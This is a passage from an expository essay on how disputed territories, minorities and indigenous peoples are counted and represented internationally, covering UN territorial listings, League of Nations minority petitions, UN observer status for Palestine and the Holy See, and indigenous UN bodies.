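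Such an estimate could easily be wrong by tens of thousands. An error that size matters greatly for aid and for establishing who has died, but very little for global weight, since 50,000 people are 0.0006% of the world's population. The choice of which list of countries to use matters far more, because a dataset limited to UN member states drops some 5.5 million Palestinians, of whom Israel's figures include only those in East Jerusalem.

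### The list of non-self-governing territories

The UN also has an openly political purpose in listing territories "whose people have not yet attained a full measure of self-government", as Chapter XI of its Charter describes them. The Charter requires the states that administer these territories to send the UN statistics on their economic, social and educational conditions. The General Assembly decides which territories to list. There are now 17, nearly all small islands under Britain, the United States, France or New Zealand. A territory can leave the list by becoming independent, joining a state, or entering free association with one, as the Cook Islands and Niue did with New Zealand. UN-Habitat notes that those two belong to UN agencies such as the World Health Organization and sign treaties, but are not UN members.

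Being on the UN list of non-self-governing territories supports a claim to self-determination, unlike having a statistical code. After Beijing took China's UN seat, it asked for Hong Kong and Macau, then under British and Portuguese rule, to be removed from the list because it regarded them as Chinese territory rather than colonies with a right to independence. The General Assembly removed them in 1972. Both still have their own entries in M49, the UN's standard list of statistical area codes, and Beijing accepts these entries with "China" in front of the name.

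Of the seven disputed territories, only Western Sahara is on the list. Spain withdrew in 1976, and Morocco now controls most of the territory. The Polisario Front, an independence movement based in Algeria, also claims it and has proclaimed a republic with a seat in the African Union. Western Sahara has its own population line, so its residents are not counted in Morocco's total. But that line includes people who moved there from Morocco and excludes Sahrawi refugees in Algeria. The UN set up a mission in 1991 to hold a referendum on the territory's future. The mission spent years deciding who was entitled to vote, and the referendum has not taken place. UN-Habitat reports a similar delay in Abyei, between Sudan and South Sudan, where the parties disagree about who may vote on which country to join. A count of residents cannot show whose views should decide the future of either place.

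### Is a separate line neutral?

Statistical bodies say that how they group and label territories carries no political meaning. The UN Statistics Division describes its groupings as "for statistical convenience". UN publications carry a disclaimer that their names and maps do not imply "the expression of any opinion whatsoever" by the Secretariat on a territory's legal status. The Council of the EU uses the code XKX for Kosovo "for practical reasons" and notes that the name is "without prejudice to positions on status".

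A separate line in a population table need not imply independence. Greenland and Hong Kong have their own lines, and hardly anybody concludes that they are independent. A separate line is also easier to undo than a merger, because a reader who thinks Taiwan belongs in China's total can add the two figures, while a reader given only the combined figure cannot separate them.

The disclaimers are less convincing where a territory is in dispute. M49 has an entry for Bouvet Island, which has no inhabitants, but none for Taiwan, which has 23 million, and statistical convenience cannot explain the difference. UN-Habitat tells staff that Taiwan has no separate status, but also offers them a footnote saying that the name implies no opinion about status.

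A territory's name can draw objections even when its population is listed separately. Taiwan News reported a complaint by Peter Chang, a member of Taiwan's government watchdog, about the label "Taiwan, Province of China", which ISO has used since 1974. Taiwan had already sued ISO in Switzerland over the label, and in 2010 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed the case as a political question.

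Listing Crimea separately in a population table could itself be a concession on its status. In 2014 the UN General Assembly asked states and international organizations to avoid any dealing "that might be interpreted as recognizing" a change in that status. Ukraine could reasonably object that a separate row looked like such recognition, even if the row did not change Russia's total. Somalia could object to a separate row for Somaliland on similar grounds.

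Whether a disputed territory's separate line in a population table is neutral therefore depends on how people use the table. The line has no effect on a world total, provided that each person is counted once. But if every line gets equal weight, whoever draws up the list decides which territories get a vote, even if footnotes explain their status. A rule based on size would reduce this discretion. The Population Reference Bureau, a research organization in Washington, lists all UN members and every "geopolitical entity" with at least 150,000 people, according to its *Methods*, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an entity. Humanists International, a campaigning body that reports on freedom of thought, instead explains its decisions case by case in *A note on countries and territories*. It includes Kosovo because many states recognize it and it asserts its own independence. Readers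 can dispute those reasons, which is harder to do when a territory is left out without explanation.

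## Petitions from minorities under the League of Nations

Listing a disputed territory separately can give its people weight of their own, but it does not let them complain about the government that rules them. Between the world wars, the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, let some minorities do so by petition. The right to petition is a right to have a complaint received, but not to attend the discussion of it, speak, or vote on the outcome.

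In October 1920 the League's Council, where the great powers had permanent seats beside a few elected members, adopted a report by the Italian delegate Tommaso Tittoni that allowed minorities to tell the League that a state had broken its promises. Under the report, their messages counted only as information, and the Council had no duty to act on them.

### The minority treaties

The promises to minorities began with a treaty that Poland signed at Versailles on 28 June 1919. In the covering letter, *Letter Addressed to M. Paderewski by the President of the Conference* (1919), the Allies told the Polish leader that Poland would sign when they confirmed its recognition as an independent state. Poland protested bitterly, according to COJS's *June 28, 1919 Treaty of Versailles and Protection of Minorities*, but it needed the recognition.

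A later study, the United Nations' *The International Protection of Minorities Under the League of Nations* (1947), lists 17 states and territories that took on such obligations. Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania, Yugoslavia and Greece, which were new or had gained territory, signed special treaties. Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Turkey had lost the war and accepted similar clauses in their peace treaties. Albania, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Iraq and Finland (for the Åland Islands only) made declarations in connection with joining the League. The last two were the Free City of Danzig and Germany. Germany's obligations lasted 15 years and covered only its part of Upper Silesia, an industrial region divided with Poland.

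The treaties promised racial, religious and linguistic minorities equality before the law, freedom of worship and the use of their own language. Minorities could run schools at their own expense, and where they were a considerable part of the local population, the state had to provide primary teaching in their language. Foreigners had no protection, but the Polish treaty reduced the risk of statelessness by making anyone born in Poland a Polish national unless they were born with another nationality.

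In Upper Silesia, officials could not question whether a person belonged to a minority. When Poland tried to keep children out of German schools for failing a German test, the Permanent Court of International Justice advised in 1931 that Poland could not exclude them. In Myanmar's 2014 census, by contrast, enumerators left people out for naming their own ethnicity.

Britain, France and Italy made no such promises about their own minorities. The French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, defended the Polish treaty by arguing that, by established European practice, the great powers asked a state to accept certain principles of government when they recognized it as new or as having gained much territory. Italy promised nothing, though it had gained the German-speaking South Tyrol in the same settlement. *Protection of Minorities*, a chapter in the League's own account of its work, explains that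 the system was meant only for countries where minorities were likely to cause particular difficulties.

In 1922 the League's Assembly, in which every member had a seat, expressed only a hope that states without minority obligations would treat their minorities at least as well as those obligations required. Latvia, Lithuania and Poland each proposed rules that would bind every state, without success. Governments without obligations replied that extending the system would "create an artificial problem" in their countries. In 1933 Haiti proposed a convention on the rights of all people, but the League took no action on it.

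### From the secretariat to the Council

Any person, association or government outside the Council could send a petition, whether or not they belonged to the minority. The League's secretariat checked each petition against five conditions the Council had set in 1923. It had to concern the treaties, come from a named and reliable source, avoid violent language and contain something new. It also could not ask for the minority to separate from its state.

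The accused government could object to the secretariat's decision to accept a petition. A British minister described two such cases to Parliament (Hansard, 1930). One petition came from Ukrainians in Lithuania and the other from Macedonians in Yugoslavia, and both objections succeeded.

If the petition passed, the accused government had three weeks to say whether it would comment and two months to do so. The secretariat then sent the petition and the comments to the members of the Council. The procedure did not provide for a reply from the petitioner.

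A Committee of Three, made up of the Council's president and two members he chose, examined the case. From 1925 the rules excluded the accused state, its neighbours, and any state where most people shared the minority's ethnicity. The committee met in private and kept no formal minutes. Government representatives sometimes explained their side in person, but according to the United Nations, no committee let a petitioner speak or sent anyone to investigate on site. The members were politicians who considered how tolerant the government was and how loyal the minority had been, as well as whether the state had broken the treaty.

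Most cases ended in this committee, either because it found no grounds for action or because it negotiated informally with the government. Under the treaties, only a member of the Council could bring a case before the full Council. The British statesman Arthur Balfour had pointed out in 1920 that this meant one government would have to accuse another. No member ever took that step on its own, so cases arrived only when a committee put them forward. (Upper Silesia had a separate procedure.)

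Petitioners could follow the Council's public debates from outside, while the accused government sat on the Council as a temporary member with full rights. Council decisions had to be unanimous, so the accused government could veto any of them. A Council member could avoid this veto by suing in the Permanent Court, whose judgments were binding. Only Germany did so. It brought three cases, all on behalf of Germans in Poland, and withdrew two of them.

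The League usually told petitioners little about what happened to their petitions. From June 1929 the Secretary-General had to tell them if he had rejected their petition at the first check, but if it went to a committee, they were not normally told the result. The British foreign secretary Austen Chamberlain defended this secrecy by comparing the committee to a confessional, in which a government could make concessions and later present them at home as its own idea. *Protection of Minorities* concedes that the secrecy also caused misunderstanding and discontent. In 1929 the Council encouraged committees to publish their results, but only if the accused government agreed. Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, told a member of Parliament that even the number of petitions from each minority was not normally public (Hansard, 1932).

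### How many petitions succeeded

The League published yearly statistics on petitions only from June 1929, so there is no single reliable count for the whole period. The League's own estimate for the earlier years leaves out Upper Silesia. Two British foreign secretaries, Arthur Henderson (Hansard, 1931) and Eden (Hansard, 1937), also gave figures to Parliament. *Mixed Commission for Upper Silesia* (Erpelding, 2017) quotes a total for 1919 to 1939.

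| Count | Period | Received | Accepted for examination | Reached the Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Protection of Minorities* | 1921 to about 1930 | About 350 | About half | 15 |
| Henderson, in Hansard | Up to April 1931 | Not given | Not given | 8, plus 32 from Upper Silesia |
| United Nations, from League statistics | June 1929 to June 1939 | 585 | 338 | Not given |
| Eden, in Hansard | 1932 to 1936 | Not given | 122, without supplementary petitions | 16 |
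| Erpelding | 1919 to 1939 | 950 | 758 | 16 |

The League's estimate and the later statistics together give about 880 to 935 petitions, depending on how much they overlap in 1929 and 1930. That is close to the 950 Erpelding quotes. But the same sources give only about 500 accepted petitions, so his figure of 758 looks much too high. His figure of 16 Council cases is probably too low for two decades, since it matches Eden's for five years alone. Adding Eden's 16 to either of the earlier counts gives 24 or 31 cases, roughly 3% of the petitions received.

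Petitioners could succeed without reaching the Council. Eden reported that about two-thirds of the 105 petitions decided between 1932 and 1936 ended with no breach established. In the other 35 or so, the petitioners got some form of satisfaction. He did not say how much, and a small concession would count the same as a full remedy.

Upper Silesia also had a local procedure under a convention that Germany and Poland signed in 1922. Felix Calonder, a former Swiss president who chaired the commission there, handled more than 3,400 minority cases in 15 years and issued formal opinions in 127 of them. The opinions were not binding, and the two governments did not always follow them. Still, his office dealt with several times as many complaints as the League's general procedure did for all the other treaties.

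### The Bernheim petition

Franz Bernheim was a Jew from German Upper Silesia who had moved to Prague. In May 1933, a few months after Hitler took power, Zionist leaders sent the League a petition in his name. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Bernheim Petition* reports that the petition asked the League to declare Germany's new anti-Jewish measures void in Upper Silesia, restore the rights of Jews there and compensate them. The region's 1922 convention guaranteed equal rights to all German nationals there. It also let members of minorities in the region petition the Council directly, so Bernheim did not need a Committee of Three or a friendly government to put his case on the agenda.

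The German delegation first tried to end the Bernheim case by declaring that Germany would respect its international obligations. JTA's *Nazis Virtually Admit Guilt in Bernheim Case* (1933) reported that the delegation blamed the violations on subordinate agencies. On 30 May, Seán Lester, the Irish delegate responsible for minority questions, recommended that Germany reinstate people who had lost their jobs or could no longer practise their professions. According to Hansard (1933), the German delegate replied that Bernheim was not entitled to bring the petition or to raise the general issue. The Council sent both objections to three jurists, with Germany abstaining. The jurists rejected them, and in June the Council adopted Lester's report.

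Germany suspended its anti-Jewish laws in Upper Silesia until the convention expired in July 1937. Erpelding cites evidence that many more Jews then complained and that officials, lawyers, doctors and employees often got their jobs back or received compensation. Germany complied unevenly, and when the convention ended, the Nazi laws applied there too. Jews elsewhere in Germany never had this protection, because Germany had made no promises about them.

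### Deskaheh in Geneva

Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief also known as Levi General, went to Geneva in 1923 on behalf of the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy of six nations that Europeans called the Iroquois. He represented the hereditary council at Grand River in Ontario, whose authority the Canadian government was trying to end. The council held that its people were allies of the British Crown and had never become Canadian subjects.

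Canada had signed no minority treaty, so Deskaheh could not use the League's procedure for minorities. The procedure would have suited him badly anyway, because a petitioner had to accept that the minority was part of the state it complained about, and the Haudenosaunee denied that they were part of Canada. He appealed instead under Article 17 of the League's Covenant, which the Haudenosaunee could use only if they were a state, because it dealt with disputes between a member and a state outside the League.

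The Netherlands had passed an earlier appeal to the League. In September 1923 Estonia, Ireland, Panama and Persia asked that the Assembly consider the case, but none sat on the Council. Britain objected that this was an internal matter of its empire, and the four states dropped the request. Deskaheh spoke at public meetings in Geneva, but the League never heard him. In 1924 Canada replaced the hereditary council with an elected one, and Deskaheh died the following year. Indigenous delegates gained regular access to the UN only decades later.

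Bernheim could rely on a treaty that already bound Germany, while Deskaheh first had to persuade governments that his people had any standing. He had a mandate from the Haudenosaunee's own council and the support of four member states, but neither was enough without recognition.

### Why the system collapsed

The League received 204 petitions in the year to May 1931, but only 57 two years later and 4 in the year before the war. Poland announced in September 1934 that it would no longer cooperate with international supervision until the same rules applied to every state. This was a serious blow, because Poland was at the centre of many disputes. But most of the fall in petitions had already happened, so Poland's decision cannot be the main cause.

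Poland's complaint about unequal obligations was fair, and the great powers never answered it well. The inequality made the treaties look like a mark of inferior status and gave the governments bound by them a respectable reason to resent supervision. Those governments also disliked supervision for other reasons, complaining that separate schools prevented national unity and that petitions supplied material for hostile propaganda.

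The charge of propaganda was mainly against kin-states, states whose own people shared the minority's ethnicity. Germany wanted to recover territory from Poland, and according to the United Nations study, it stirred up discontent among German minorities. The system encouraged this because suing another state was burdensome and unpleasant, so a kin-state was the Council member most likely to do it. Ukrainians and Jews had no kin-state to sue for them.

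Loss of political support explains the collapse of the petition system in the 1930s better than weak enforcement does. The Council had only persuasion and publicity from the start, so weak enforcement explains why the system achieved little but not why it broke down when it did. In the 1920s the great powers broadly agreed that small states should keep their promises, and small states cared about the great powers' opinion. Germany left the League in October 1933, and that agreement did not last.

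The United Nations study nevertheless concludes that minorities' rights were on the whole protected and that minorities nowhere faced a regime of persecution. The second claim is hard to accept given the Bernheim case. The study attributes the protection mainly to political conditions and secondarily to the League's procedure.

The better evidence that the system restrained governments to some degree comes from particular cases. After negotiations with a committee of the Council, Poland paid 2.7 million gold francs to 500 settlers, and Romania paid 700,000 to landowners of Hungarian origin. Erpelding finds that pressure from the Council and Calonder's work together produced concrete results in Upper Silesia, even against Nazi Germany. Some governments also gave way before a committee had begun its work. The statistics may understate the system's effect, because it is impossible to count how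 often the prospect of a petition held a government back.

### Complaints under today's treaties

People can now complain to several UN committees that monitor human rights treaties. The best known is the Human Rights Committee, whose 18 independent experts monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A complainant normally has to go through domestic courts first. The state then replies, the complainant can answer, and the committee publishes its conclusions. No government has to sponsor the case, and the accused state has no vote on it.

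Some of the League's limits remain. The procedure is mostly in writing, and the committee cannot force a state to comply. It also covers only states that have accepted an optional protocol, and Britain, China and the United States have not.

The procedure also offers little to a people that claims self-determination. Bernard Ominayak, chief of the Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree community in Alberta, complained that Canada had allowed oil and gas companies to damage his people's land. In 1990 the committee held that an individual could not use the procedure to claim self-determination, because that right belongs to peoples. But it found that Canada had violated the band members' right, as a minority, to enjoy their own culture.

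## Observer status at the United Nations

Observer status is a right to attend an international body, and usually to speak in it, without a vote. It lets observers take part in debates between governments, which a complaint to a UN human rights committee does not, even if the committee finds a state at fault. The UN Charter does not mention observer status. According to the United Nations' *About Permanent Observers*, the practice dates from 1946, when the Secretary-General accepted a permanent observer from Switzerland. States outside the UN can apply if they belong to one of its specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Organizations and national movements need a General Assembly resolution.

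Permanent members of the Security Council can veto an application for membership, but not a resolution granting observer status. The applicant still needs support from member states. IITC, an indigenous organization, warns that indigenous nations would find it hard to get sponsors and that finding them might take a long time.

### What different observers may do

The Assembly decides what each observer may do, so observers' rights can differ widely. The table shows Palestine's rights since September 2024. The last column covers the International Committee of the Red Cross, an observer since 1990, and the Order of Malta, an observer since 1994. The Order of Malta is a Catholic order that has diplomatic relations with many states but no territory.

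| Right in the Assembly | Holy See | State of Palestine | European Union | Red Cross committee, Order of Malta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speak on agenda items | After the last member state | In the order it asks, like a member | Among the major groups of states | After states |
| Join the yearly general debate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reply | Yes | Yes, also for a group of states | Once per item | No set right |
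| Put forward texts | Only as co-sponsor, on texts that mention it | Any text, alone or with others | Orally, if its member states agree | No |
| Sit | Just after the members | Among the members, in alphabetical order | With the observers | With the observers |
| Stand for office | No | Only for the Assembly's own offices | No | No |
| Vote | No | No | No | No |

The Holy See's rights come from resolution 58/314 of 2004. According to the UN Secretary-General's *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004), a member must ask before the Assembly acts on a text that the Holy See co-sponsors. The Holy See also cannot appeal against a chair's ruling or move to close a debate, both of which Palestine can now do.

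The European Union obtained wide observer rights through resolution 65/276 in May 2011, after a first attempt failed in September 2010 when members voted 76 to 71 to postpone the matter. The encyclopedia article *United Nations General Assembly observers* describes the EU as the only international organization with such wide rights at that time. Each of its 27 member states already has a vote, so the EU's observer status gives an additional voice to people who are well represented.

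Some observers can vote outside the Assembly's ordinary meetings. Many UN conferences are open to "all States", so the Holy See and Palestine can vote and stand for office at them as members do. The Holy See could also vote in the elections of judges for the international tribunals on Yugoslavia and Rwanda, because the tribunals' statutes gave that right to non-member states with permanent observer missions.

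### Palestine's rights from 1974 to 2024

In October 1974 the General Assembly invited the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), a coalition of Palestinian movements, to its debate on Palestine. A month later it made the PLO an observer in all its work. In December 1988, after the PLO's parliament had declared independence, the Assembly changed the delegation's name to "Palestine" but left its rights largely unchanged. A 1998 resolution added several rights, including the right to speak in the general debate and to co-sponsor draft resolutions on Palestine and the Middle East.

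Palestine applied for full membership in 2011, but the application stalled in the Security Council. In November 2012 the Assembly made Palestine a non-member observer state, by 138 votes to 9 with 41 abstentions. The new status added little to what its delegates could do in the Assembly but made it much easier for Palestine to join treaties open to all states. The resolution also preserved the PLO's role as representative of the Palestinian people, which matters to refugees who live outside the West Bank and Gaza.

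On 18 April 2024 the United States vetoed Palestine's application for UN membership, which twelve members of the Security Council supported. On 10 May the General Assembly adopted resolution ES-10/23, *Admission of new Members to the United Nations* (2024), by 143 votes to 9, with 25 abstentions. The Assembly asked the Council to reconsider the application and gave Palestine most of the rights in its column of the table. Palestine can submit texts on any subject, propose agenda items, speak for groups of states and raise procedural motions. The Assembly granted these rights "on an exceptional basis and without setting a precedent", wording that suits governments such as Russia and China, which do not want Kosovo or Taiwan to ask for the same.

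### Why Palestine still cannot vote

The Assembly cannot give Palestine a vote by resolution, because the Charter reserves votes for members and admitting a member requires the Security Council's recommendation. The Charter also reserves seats on the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council for members, so Palestine cannot stand for election to either.

The Charter does not reserve the Assembly's own offices in the same way. The UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of General Assembly resolution ES-10/23* (2024) therefore lets Palestinian delegates run for president of the Assembly and for posts in its main committees, and lets Palestine itself run for vice-president. The note also confirms that Palestine's observer status is unchanged.

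Opponents disagreed about what the Assembly had done. According to the United Nations (2024) record of the debate, Israel's delegate accused members of "totally bypassing the Security Council", while the American delegate stressed that Palestine's status had not changed. The Secretary-General's note supports the American reading. Hungary made the narrower and better objection that the Assembly could not declare Palestine qualified for membership before the Council had recommended it. But the declaration has no legal effect until the Council acts, so the objection does not affect the new speaking and sponsoring rights.

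The risk of losing American funding is a further reason for caution. A 1990 United States law bars funding for any UN body that gives the PLO the same standing as member states. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, when the agency admitted Palestine in 2011. In May 2024 the American delegate told the Assembly that Palestine "does not have the same standing as a Member State", which closely follows the wording of the law.

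### Recognitions and visa refusals

Australia, Britain, Canada and Portugal recognized Palestine on 21 September 2025, and France and several smaller European states followed within days. By the end of the month, on the usual count, 157 of the UN's 193 members recognized it, including four of the Security Council's five permanent members. Britain had abstained on the membership vote in 2024 and might vote differently in future, but an American veto would still block an application.

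On 29 August, before the recognitions, the United States had refused or revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials. The State Department cited national security and broken commitments, according to UN News' *UN backs Abbas video address after US visa refusal* (2025). In *Participation by the State of Palestine during the 80th session* (2025), UN Watch, a campaign group that often defends Israel, describes the refusal as a response to the planned recognitions.

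Under a 1947 agreement, the United States must generally let diplomats reach the UN's headquarters in New York. The US government says it may refuse visas on grounds of security, extremism or foreign policy. In 1988 it kept out the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva so that he could speak. In 2025 members voted 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, for a recorded speech instead of a move (United Nations, 2025).

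The United States again refused visas to the Palestinian delegation in September 2026. Associated Press' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026) reports that the State Department cited Palestinian cases against Israel at international courts among its reasons, and that diplomats already accredited in New York could still attend. The Assembly voted 152 to 3, with 4 abstentions, to let Abbas speak by video again. Palestine had submitted the text itself, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN approves Abbas video address after US visa refusal*.

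The Palestinian foreign ministry claimed, in WAFA's *152 countries reject US decision to bar Palestinian delegation* (2026), that the vote had foiled attempts to silence Palestine. That is only partly true, because a president can give a speech to the hall by video but cannot meet other leaders there, and much of the week's diplomacy happens in such meetings.

American pressure also limited the new right to stand for office. Riyad Mansour, Palestine's envoy, withdrew from the race for Assembly president in February 2026. His mission gave "prevailing conditions in Palestine" as the reason, but Massoud (2026), in *Palestinian UN envoy withdraws bid for General Assembly presidency*, cites sources who say the United States and Israel had pressed the Arab states to make him withdraw.

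In May, under US pressure, Palestine gave up a bid for one of the 21 vice-presidencies, although 143 governments had voted to give it the right to stand. NPR's *Palestinians drop bid for a senior U.N. role after U.S. pressure* (2026) reports from a leaked cable that the State Department had told its embassy in Jerusalem to threaten the delegation's visas. The Assembly president's spokesperson said that Palestine would have won the post, since its regional group had four candidates for four places, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *السلطة الفلسطينية تسحب ترشيح رياض منصور لمنصب في الأمم المتحدة*.

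### The Holy See

The observer seat belongs to the Holy See, meaning the pope and the central government of the Catholic Church, and not to Vatican City, the territory of less than half a square kilometre created by a 1929 treaty with Italy. The Holy See had no territory between 1870 and 1929 but still exchanged ambassadors with states. It has been a UN observer since 1964 and has never sought full membership. In the 1929 treaty, it promised to stay out of worldly disputes between states unless the parties jointly appealed to it.

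The American group Catholics for a Free Choice campaigned from 1999 to reduce the Holy See to the status of a non-governmental organization, which other religions have. The group objected above all to the Holy See's influence on women's health. At the 1994 population conference in Cairo, the Holy See took part as a state and opposed language that might imply a right to abortion. Such conferences try to reach consensus, so a determined participant can delay a text even with little support. The final document ruled out promoting abortion as a method of family planning.

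The Holy See's defenders can point to its long record as a legal person among states. Resolution 58/314, reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*, lists the Holy See's treaties and memberships and notes that it contributes to the UN's costs. Members adopted the resolution by consensus, and the Holy See thanked them for this in its *Declaration after the adoption of the draft resolution A/58/L.64* (2004).

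Population cannot justify the Holy See's observer seat. Fewer than a thousand people live in Vatican City. Nearly all of the world's 1.4 billion or so Catholics already have a government at the UN, and most have never had a say in who speaks for the Church. But the Holy See cannot vote in the General Assembly, so its seat does not reduce the voting weight of people in other states.

The harder comparison is with Taiwan, which has 23 million people and an elected government but no observer seat. The Assembly declared in resolution 58/314 that it is in the UN's interest "that all States be invited to participate in its work", and Taiwan fits the ordinary criteria for a state at least as well as the Holy See does. The difference is that Taiwan faces an objection from a powerful member, whereas almost no member objects to the Holy See. This inconsistency is a better argument for admitting Taiwan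 as an observer than for removing the Holy See.

### Taiwan at the World Health Assembly

Taiwan had observer status for a time at the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states. In 2004 members voted 133 to 25 against discussing the idea. In 2008 Taiwan elected a president, Ma Ying-jeou, who accepted a formula under which both sides belonged to one China but differed over what that meant. Beijing dropped its objection, and from 2009 WHO's director-general invited a delegation each year under the name "Chinese Taipei".

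Each invitation covered a single meeting. In 2016 Taiwan elected Tsai Ing-wen, who did not accept the formula. That year's invitation arrived shortly before she took office and for the first time mentioned the one-China principle and resolution 2758, the 1971 decision on China's UN seat. WHO sent no invitation in 2017, explaining that the two sides no longer had an understanding. Taiwan's population, health service and usefulness to WHO had changed little since the year before.

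Palestine's observer status in the World Health Assembly has been more secure than Taiwan's, despite objections from the United States and Israel. In May 2024 the Assembly voted to extend Palestine's rights there to match those it has at the UN. A resolution with majority support lasts longer than a yearly invitation that depends on one member's consent, but Taiwan did not have the votes for a resolution. Observer status can survive a powerful member's objection if most other members support the observer, which a people with few allies cannot count on.

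### Real influence or a substitute for membership?

The best evidence that observer status brings influence comes from treaties. In April 2012 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court declined to act on a Palestinian request because it was unclear whether Palestine was a state, and left that question to UN bodies or the court's member states. The Assembly's vote followed in November. Palestine joined the court in 2015, and in November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, his former defence minister and a Hamas commander. The United States now cites such cases as a reason to refuse visas, which suggests that observer status has practical effects.

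Sponsoring resolutions can also matter more than voting. One extra vote would not have changed the result of any of the Assembly decisions on Palestine described here, but a delegation that writes a resolution decides what the others vote on. In September 2024 Palestine used its new right to table a resolution demanding that Israel end its presence in the occupied territories within 12 months. It passed by 124 votes to 14, with 43 abstentions. Israel did not comply, and the Assembly cannot enforce such demands even when a member sponsors them.

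This influence belongs first to the delegation. Abbas last won an election in 2005, and Israel's delegate objected in 2024 that his Palestinian Authority does not control its own territory. Many member governments have weaker mandates, but Palestinians who oppose the PLO gain little from its extra rights.

People who regard observer status as a substitute for membership can point to when Palestine's status changed. The Assembly raised it in 2012, after Palestine's membership application had stalled in the Security Council, and added to Palestine's rights in 2024, after the American veto. Governments could show support without committing to much. France voted for the 2024 resolution, ES-10/23, but did not recognize Palestine until 16 months later. The United Arab Emirates, which introduced the resolution, admitted that it "does not do justice to the State of Palestine".

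Observer status, though, does not appear to keep anyone from becoming a member. Austria, Finland, Italy and Japan were all observers before they joined, and Switzerland chose to remain one until 2002. The veto keeps Palestine out, and it would exist with or without the extra rights. Those rights have not weakened Palestine's demand for a vote either. Yeni Şafak's *Palestinian envoy tells UN people 'cannot celebrate a ceasefire'* reports that Mansour again called for full membership on 1 December 2026, when Palestine was still a non-member observer state. That evening the Assembly passed another resolution on a peaceful settlement, on which Palestine had no vote. Gulf Times' *UNGA adopts resolution on peaceful settlement of Palestine by overwhelming majority* (2026) describes the majority as overwhelming.

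## Indigenous bodies inside the United Nations

Indigenous peoples take part in the UN's work mainly through two advisory bodies, the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues in New York and the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in Geneva. No indigenous people has a seat in the General Assembly like Palestine's, which lets its delegates speak and table resolutions. Indigenous peoples have also asked for a status that would let their own governments and councils attend other UN meetings. Member states promised in 2014 to consider this and have not yet decided.

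### Peoples, minorities and NGOs

When governments need a definition, they often turn to Convention 169, a 1989 treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Under Article 1, a people is indigenous if it descends from the population that lived in a country or region when it was conquered or colonized or when its present borders were drawn, and if it keeps some or all of its own social, economic, cultural and political institutions. The convention also covers tribal peoples, whose customs and conditions set them apart from the rest of the nation, whether or not they were there first. For both groups, self-identification is a fundamental criterion. Only about two dozen states have ratified the convention. Its drafters added that the word "peoples" had no implications for rights under international law, because governments feared it would imply a right to self-determination.

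The General Assembly accepted that right in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which it adopted in September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against, although all four later endorsed it. The Declaration is not a treaty and contains no definition of indigenous peoples. Five of its articles matter most here:

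| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | Indigenous peoples have the right to self-determination and may freely determine their political status |
| 4 | In exercising it, they have the right to govern their internal and local affairs, and to ways of financing this |
| 18 | They may take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures |
| 19 | States must consult them through their own institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or measures that may affect them |
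| 46 | Nothing in the Declaration authorizes any action that would break up a state or impair its territorial integrity or political unity |

The right to self-determination in Article 3 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is in tension with Article 46, which protects the territorial integrity of states. Most governments reconcile the two by reading self-determination as self-government inside the existing state, which is roughly what Article 4 describes.

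A minority differs from the rest of a country's population in ethnicity, religion or language. Treaties give minority rights to individuals, which is why the Lubicon Cree could win their case against Canada on culture but not on self-determination. Indigenous rights belong to the people as a whole and depend on history and land rather than population size, so the Inuit are indigenous in Greenland even though they are a large majority there.

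An NGO is an association that people join for some purpose, whereas an indigenous government makes rules for the people it governs. *Discussions and outcomes of the two intersessional meetings* (2025), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and co-authors, concludes that indigenous peoples "are therefore not NGOs". Until 2024, though, a chief or an elected indigenous president who wanted to address the UN Human Rights Council had to attend on behalf of an NGO with UN consultative status. A committee of 19 governments screens applications for that status.

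### How many indigenous people there are

The usual estimate of the world's indigenous population is 476 million, about 6% of all people, from a report the ILO published in 2019. A state of that size would be the third largest in the world by population. The UN previously used a figure of 370 million, and most of the difference must come from method, since no population grows that fast.

The estimate relies largely on national censuses and surveys, in which governments decide which groups to name. The ILO places about 70% of the total in Asia and the Pacific. That share is hard to reach without counting India's Scheduled Tribes (104 million in the 2011 census) and China's officially recognized minorities (more than 110 million in 2010). Both governments deny that their countries have indigenous peoples in the UN's sense. Without these two groups, the world total would fall to roughly 260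 million.

The estimate can also be too low. France, for example, does not ask about ethnicity in its census, so it has no count of the indigenous peoples of French Guiana. The United States census lets people name their own group, including the Taíno, a Caribbean people that many histories describe as extinct. The United Confederation of Taíno People told the Expert Mechanism in July 2026 that more than 112,000 people had identified as Taíno in the 2020 census, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

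Getting recognized by states is enough of an obstacle that Albert Barume, the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, devoted his first thematic report to it. He presented the report in September 2025, according to GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2025).

### The Permanent Forum and the Expert Mechanism

| | Permanent Forum | Expert Mechanism |
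|---|---|---|
| Origin | Economic and Social Council, 2000 | Human Rights Council, 2007 |
| Members | 16 independent experts | 7 independent experts (5 until 2016) |
| Selection | The Economic and Social Council elects 8 whom governments nominate; its president appoints 8 after consulting indigenous organizations | The Human Rights Council appoints one from each indigenous region |
| Term | Three years, renewable once | Three years, renewable once |
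| Reports to | Economic and Social Council | Human Rights Council |
| Main work | A yearly session, with recommendations to governments and UN agencies | A yearly study, a yearly report, and advice to particular countries |

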